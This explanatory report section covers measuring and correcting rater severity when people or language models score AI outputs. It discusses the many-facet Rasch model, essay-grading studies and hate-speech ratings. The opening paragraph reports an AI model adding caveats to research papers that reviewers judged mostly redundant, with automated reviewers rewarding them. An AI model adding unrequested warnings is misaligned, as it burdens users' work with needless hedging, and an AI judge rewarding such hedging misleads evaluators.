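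When nobody can check the outcome, evaluators can at least recruit labellers who are likely to lean in different directions. For example, automated reviewers rewarded the caveats that GPT-6 Astra added to research papers, although PhD students considered most of the ones they checked redundant. If all the labels had come from peer reviewers who also like such caveats, the automated reviewers might have seemed well calibrated.

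## Measuring how severe each rater is

A peer reviewer who likes caveats and a student who finds them tiresome may give the same paper different marks. Psychologists call a rater severe if that rater consistently gives lower marks than others do for the same work. Exam boards have long estimated severity and adjusted for it through scale calibration, which places the work, the questions and the raters on one scale. The method suits AI evaluations in which people or automated judges give marks instead of yes-or-no verdicts.

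### The many-facet Rasch model

In 1960 the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published a simple form of item response theory, in which questions differ only in difficulty. John Linacre extended it in 1989 to cover raters, and Linacre, Wright and Lunz (1990), in *A Facets Model for Judgmental Scoring*, applied a version with judge severity to a real test. Each influence on the mark is a "facet", hence the name many-facet Rasch model:

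log(P_k / P_{k−1}) = quality − item difficulty − rater severity − step k

P_k is the probability that a rater gives mark k, and P_{k−1} is the probability of the next mark down. The left side is therefore the logarithm of the odds of the higher of two adjacent marks. The right side has four terms:

- Quality is how good the piece of work is.
- Item difficulty is how hard it is to score well on a particular question or criterion. Grammar may be harder than general impression, for example.
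- Rater severity is how much a rater lowers the odds of the higher mark.
- The category step is how hard it is to get from mark k−1 to mark k. Moving from 4 to 5 may take a bigger improvement than moving from 2 to 3.

All four terms are in logits, the unit of log odds. Zero logits means even odds, or a 50% chance of the higher mark. Each additional logit multiplies the odds by e, about 2.72.

Suppose two raters each decide whether an essay passes. For rater A, whose severity is 0, the four terms add up to zero, so the odds of a pass are 1 and the essay has a 50% chance of passing. Rater B has a severity of 1, which lowers the odds to 1/2.72 = 0.37 and the chance of passing to 0.37/1.37, or about 27%.

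The same difference in severity matters less for a better essay. If A has a 90% chance of passing an essay, B has a 77% chance, but if A has a 99% chance, B has a 97% chance. A constant difference in logits also doesn't lower every essay's average mark by the same amount. On a scale from 0 to 2 with steps at −1 and +1, one logit of extra severity lowers the average mark of a middling essay from 1.0 to 0.6, but that of an excellent essay, four logits better, only from 1.95 to 1.88.

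### Shared essays and the position of zero

If raters A and B each mark a different half of the essays and B's marks are lower, B may be more severe or may have had worse essays. To settle this, both raters need to mark some of the same essays.

Thomas Eckes analysed the writing section of TestDaF, an exam in German as a foreign language, for the Council of Europe's *Reference Supplement to the Manual for Relating Language Examinations* (2009). Eighteen raters marked the essays. Two of them differed in severity by 2.85 logits but gave almost the same average mark, 3.45 and 3.48, because they had marked different candidates. After the model adjusted for this, their expected averages for comparable candidates were 3.15 and 3.94. Across all 18 raters, severity ranged over 4.64 logits, nearly a third of the range in the candidates' ability, despite extensive training.

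This comparison depended on one rater, who re-marked two essays from each of the other 17. Without that rater, the others would have split into three groups with no essays in common, and nobody could have compared severity between the groups. Two raters can be compared without sharing any essays, as long as a chain of shared essays connects them.

The model also needs a zero point. Adding one logit to every essay's quality and every rater's severity would leave the predicted marks unchanged, so the marks alone can't show where zero severity lies. Eckes set the raters' average severity to zero, which works for comparing raters. But if they are all too harsh, the average rater will still appear to have no tilt. To find out whether automated judges are too harsh, an evaluator has to anchor the scale to something outside the panel, such as marks from trained people. Any tilt in the human marks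 then carries over into the result, as it does with the corrections for yes-or-no verdicts.

### Twelve judges of student essays

*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, August 2026) measured how severely 12 language models mark essays. Each model marked 977 Portuguese practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national school-leaving exam, and 1,400 English essays from ASAP, a public collection. The ENEM essays were marked from 0 to 1,000. Each model marked every essay at least three times. Sunkavalli fixed the main hypotheses and analyses before collecting the full data.

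On the Portuguese essays, the most lenient judge averaged 30 points above the human marks and the most severe averaged 189 below, a spread of 219 points. Yet every judge's marks correlated with the human marks at between 0.47 and 0.56. Adding or subtracting the same number of points from every mark doesn't change the correlation, so correlation can't be used to detect severity.

The table shows six of the judges. The typical error is the square root of the mean squared error. Mean squared error equals bias² plus variance, so we can also calculate what the typical error would be with each judge's average error removed.

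| Judge | Average error | Correlation with human marks | Typical error | Typical error without the average error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +30 | 0.50 | 183 | 180 |
| Nova 2 Lite | −23 | 0.50 | 165 | 163 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −56 | 0.51 | 170 | 161 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −147 | 0.56 | 216 | 158 |
| Nova Lite | −148 | 0.47 | 216 | 157 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −189 | 0.53 | 243 | 153 |

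Sonnet 4.6 has the largest error of the 12 judges, but the smallest once each judge's average error is subtracted. The same correction moves Llama 3.3, the only lenient judge, from the middle of the group to last place. A school that can calibrate its judge should therefore choose a different judge from a school that can't.

The human marks in this part of the study came from websites that correct practice essays, and nobody recorded who gave them. The zero point is therefore uncertain. This doesn't affect the 219-point spread, but it does affect how many judges count as lenient. One of the 12 judges is lenient relative to the human marks, while six are lenient relative to the panel's own average, which is 88 points lower.

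The English essays have a better reference because two trained people marked each one. Their average severity differed by about 1% of the scale or less, while the gap between the harshest and most lenient automated judges was 15% to 33%. Eleven judges will naturally vary over a wider range than two people, so Sunkavalli also compared standard deviations, and the judges' was still 8 to 15 times as large. All 11 judges in this part of the study marked lower than the trained raters on all four sets of essays.

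### Steadier marks without greater accuracy

Averaging repeated marks from the same judge made the result steadier. Nine of the 12 judges were consistent enough by Sunkavalli's criterion with one marking per essay, and the other three needed two. But only about 19% of the variation among marks for the same Portuguese essay came from differences between a judge's repeated marks. Most of the rest came from differences in severity between judges and from their different opinions of particular essays, which repeated marking by the same judge doesn't remove.

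Temperature, a setting that adds randomness to a model's output, accounted for 38% to 100% of the variation between repeats, depending on the judge. Setting it to zero changed severity by at most 9 points out of 1,000.

Sunkavalli judged accuracy against the typical difference between the two trained raters. Even with three markings averaged, the best judge beat that benchmark on only one of the four English sets.

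### Anchoring on human marks

The simplest remedy is to subtract the judge's average error on human-marked "anchor" essays from every mark it gives. Prediction-powered inference is similar but corrects a total instead of each mark. For the Portuguese essays, subtracting the average error reduced the average judge's typical error from 191 points to 167 with ten anchor essays, 162 with 30 and 160 with 100. Linear re-scaling, which can also stretch or compress the marks, reduced it to 154, but the further gain was too small to distinguish from chance. A more flexible method that matched the whole distribution of marks did worse, at 178, probably because 100 essays were too few for it.

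The effect on pass rates was larger. Sunkavalli set a pass mark of 600 and looked at Nova Lite, the most severe of the cheaper judges:

| | Wrongly failed | Wrongly passed | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original marks | 56% | 1% | 57% |
| After subtracting the average error | 10% | 16% | 26% |

Calibration cut wrongful fails from 56% to 10% of all essays, but raised wrongful passes from 1% to 16%. As in the clinical-error tests, moving a threshold replaced some errors of one kind with errors of the other, although here the total also fell by more than half. About a quarter of essays were still on the wrong side of the pass mark, so Sunkavalli concluded that none of these judges should make pass-or-fail decisions unassisted. He added the calibration tests after registering the study, so they are more exploratory than the severity results.

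An anchor sample also has to come from the task being marked. Llama 3.3 marked the Portuguese essays slightly too high but the English ones too low by an average of 19% of the scale. Even on the same Portuguese essays, asking for one overall mark instead of five separate marks changed some judges' severity by more than half a standard deviation of the human marks. The judges' order from lenient to severe stayed much the same when Sunkavalli reworded the Portuguese marking guide, but not when he reworded the English one.

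### Changes between versions

Human raters can become more severe or more lenient over time, and *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) notes that exam programmes need to monitor this drift. An automated judge can change all at once, when its provider replaces the model. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models on the Portuguese essays:

| Change of model | Change in average mark |
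| --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 to Llama 4 | −71 |

All five changes were larger than chance would explain. They followed no pattern a school could predict, since Claude Sonnet became more lenient in one update and more severe in the next. If a school had switched from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 between two years, equally good students would have seemed to get worse by 133 points. Anchoring each version separately on 100 essays removed this false decline on average, though any one calibration was typically off by 6.6 points.

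Agreement with human marks clearly changed in four of the five cases, although Sunkavalli had expected only severity to change. A school could therefore notice many updates by tracking agreement, but it wouldn't learn whether marks had gone up or down.

Re-marking a fixed set of essays shows both the size and the direction of a change. With 20 essays, this method had at least an 86% chance of detecting each of the four larger changes. Detecting the 19-point change took about 100 essays. Model makers also withdraw old versions. Sonnet 4 became unavailable partway through the study, which Sunkavalli noticed because he regularly sent every judge the same 12 essays. The five comparisons cover models as a cloud service delivered them, so changes in the service's software could account for part of the differences.

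### When severity changes a ranking

Someone who needs only a ranking may not care about severity, since a uniform bias like the strict grader's doesn't change the order. The same applies when one judge marks every chatbot's answers and is equally severe towards each chatbot.

Sunkavalli tested whether severity distorts the choice of a judge. He ranked the judges by their agreement with human marks, using a measure that counts large disagreements more heavily and is therefore partly sensitive to severity. He then estimated each judge's severity on half of the essays, subtracted it from the marks on the other half and ranked the judges again. Sixteen pairs of judges changed places, but the largest reversal was a difference of 0.029 in agreement, and shuffled corrections could produce reversals of up to 0.107 by chance. He therefore found no reliable reversal, though the test could have missed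 any smaller than about 0.11, a large margin given that the judges' agreement scores ranged only from 0.18 to 0.38.

Rankings can be wrong when different raters mark different work. Suppose chatbot A deserves an average of 5.2 and chatbot B an average of 5.0. One rater is fair and the other marks everything a point too low. If the strict rater marks three quarters of A's answers and a quarter of B's, A will average 4.45 and B 4.75, which puts B ahead. Giving both raters the same mix of answers would prevent this, as would correcting for severity, if both raters mark enough of the same answers to estimate it.

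Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026) write in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* that human ratings of AI output often come from small, temporary groups of workers. Exam boards, by contrast, tend to use large pools of trained raters, in which a few severe ones make little difference. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish used the many-facet model to correct ratings in an OpenAI dataset, in which 15 people rated news summaries from 19 sources, mostly language models. Among the models, T5 had the highest average rating, followed by a model trained on human-written summaries and then one trained on human feedback. After the correction, two models trained on human feedback ranked first and second.

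This shows that the choice of analysis can change a ranking, but it is weaker evidence that rater severity had distorted the original one. Most raters scored all 19 summaries of each article they received, so a uniformly severe rater would have lowered every source's average by a similar amount. A version of the analysis without any terms for raters also produced part of the reordering, moving the third-placed model up to second. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, who describe the results as a proof of concept, fitted the statistical model separately for each source because a joint version didn't work. Separate fits may have different zero points, which would make the quality estimates hard to compare.

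Severity matters most when someone compares a score with a fixed standard. On one set of English essays with a pass mark of 4 out of 6, the uncalibrated judges wrongly failed between 11% and 86% of all essays, with a median of 66%. A trained person wrongly failed 4%. Fixed standards are also common in AI evaluation. A developer might release a model only if its average safety score exceeds 4.5, or a website might remove every post that scores above 7 for hatefulness. Severity also matters when someone compares this year's scores with last year's or combines scores from several judges.

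### Nine models on a human scale of hate speech

A single severity figure is an average, so it can hide that a rater is harsh on some questions and mild on others. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, looked for such differences in ratings of hate speech. They used 50,070 social media comments that 11,143 people had rated on ten items, ranging from whether a comment is disrespectful to whether it calls for genocide. They used the human ratings to set how hateful each comment was and how difficult each item was, then placed nine language models on the same scale.

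A high score on this scale means more hate, so a severe rater is one who is less inclined to flag a comment as hateful. All nine models were less severe than the median person, so they flagged hatefulness more readily. GPT-5.4 was closest to the median person at −0.18 logits, Claude Opus 4.6 was at −0.49, and Llama 3.3 70B was furthest away at −1.27. For the same comment and item, Llama's odds of choosing the more hateful of two adjacent answers were about three times GPT-5.4's. Across a wider set of 33 models, more capable models tended to be more severe, with a correlation of 0.52.

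That overall tilt hid an opposite one on the gravest items. When asked directly whether a comment was hate speech, all nine models were even readier to say so than their overall severity predicted. On dehumanisation, violence and genocide, they were generally less ready. Two comments illustrate the gap:

| Comment | Question | People who agreed | Models that agreed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Swears at an immigrant and tells them to learn the language | Does it dehumanise? | 65% | 22% |
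| Describes violence against disabled people | Does it call for violence? | about 88% | about 88% |
| The same comment | Does it call for mass killing? | 75% | 11% |

Sachdeva and Boudol suggest that models read the most severe items more literally than people do, but apply the general label "hate speech" to almost any negative language near the name of a group. If a website made the models apply every label more strictly to reduce needless flags, the models would miss even more of what people see as calls for genocide.

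Of the 90 combinations of model and item, 30 differed significantly from what the model's overall severity predicted. At the usual 5% level, chance alone would produce four or five. Of the 126 combinations of model and target group, 82 differed significantly. All nine models were more likely to rate comments about Muslims as hateful than their overall severity predicted, and most were less likely to do so for comments about gay people. This is the rater's version of differential item functioning. The models are again being compared with human raters, so the result for Muslims could mean that the models are oversensitive or that the people who rated those comments were not sensitive enough.

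The order of the questions also affected the ratings. Asking about genocide first and general sentiment last made most models less likely to flag hatefulness. The change was statistically significant for the four least capable models, whose odds of choosing a more hateful answer fell by 24% to 46%.

### Answers in the wrong order

The category steps can also reveal problems. On a working scale, each step is harder than the last, so "strongly agree" takes more evidence than "agree". If the steps are out of order, some answers are never the most likely choice. For example, on a three-answer scale with steps at +1 and −1, a comment at the midpoint of the scale would get the middle answer only 16% of the time and each extreme 42% of the time.

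When Sachdeva and Boudol fitted a scale to the models' ratings alone, the items on disrespect and humiliation worked well, but the answer steps for dehumanisation, violence and genocide had no clear order. An evaluator who averaged those answers as the numbers 1 to 5 would wrongly assume that the steps were in order and evenly spaced.

The usual test of agreement didn't expose the problem, because raters can agree closely while all misusing the same categories. On violence, the models' agreement with one another was 0.76, where 1 is perfect. Human raters produce disordered steps too. They had used the genocide item's five answers so poorly that the dataset's creators merged them into two. Merging categories would probably help with the models too.

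### When one severity number is not enough

Tilt can vary with the quality of the work as well as with the question and the group. On the Portuguese essays, Sunkavalli's judges scored the weakest fifth an average of 62 points above the human marks and the strongest fifth an average of 216 points below. Adding the panel's average shortfall of 88 points to every mark would leave the weakest essays 150 points too high and the strongest 128 too low. A similar pattern could also explain why so many essays wrongly passed after Nova Lite's calibration.

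Those figures exaggerate the problem. Some essays are in the bottom fifth only because a person happened to mark them too low, and any other rater would tend to mark them higher. Sunkavalli avoided this effect on the English essays by grouping them by one trained rater's scores and comparing the judges' scores with the other rater's. The pattern remained on two sets, disappeared on a third and reversed on the fourth. Evaluators therefore need to check for the pattern on their own task, using anchor essays from the whole range of quality.

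The standard many-facet model doesn't account for any of this variation unless the analyst adds terms for it. Mignemi, Martinková and Paganin (2026), in *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model*, point out that it also assumes all raters are equally consistent, and that analysts usually assume the order of the work doesn't affect severity. They propose a version in which a rater's mark can depend on the piece they saw just before. This might matter for an automated judge that marks a batch of essays in one prompt.

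An analyst can check the assumptions by comparing each mark with the one the statistical model predicts. Ratings from language models may fail this check in unfamiliar ways. In Sunkavalli's data, the marks varied less around the predictions than they would if the assumptions held, probably because each judge gave all five marks for an essay in one reply and its general impression affected them all. He therefore confirmed the order of severity with plain averages, which he could do because the judges in each part of the study had all marked the same essays. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) caution in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* that AI benchmark data often differs from the human test data for which psychologists developed these methods.

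The variation that remains after correcting for rater severity can be informative. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, fitted the many-facet model separately to ratings of 1,600 news summaries by eight people and by 17 small open models. They took the gap between each summary's actual and predicted marks as a sign of how hard it was to judge. People and models agreed moderately on which summaries were good (correlation 0.37) but hardly at all on which were hard to judge (rank correlation 0.09). When only the larger models and the expert raters were included, the first correlation rose to 0.69 and the second stayed at 0.09.

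The models had particular trouble judging consistency, which is whether a summary's claims match the article. Cong and colleagues counted a judgement as hard if its remaining error was above the group's median. By that standard, 75% of consistency judgements were hard for the models and 51% for people. For coherence, the figures were 35% and 57%. An evaluator with limited money for human labels could spend more on consistency. But the measure averages absolute errors, so it doesn't show whether the models' marks are too high or too low.

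Re-scaling also can't fix a judge that measures the wrong thing. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) recommend it for judges of text whose marks are merely out of line with people's, but found that it would not help with judges of images, which seemed to assess a different quality. If a judge rewards long essays and people reward clear ones, subtracting the judge's average error will make its average mark match people's, but long, muddled essays will still score higher than short, clear ones.
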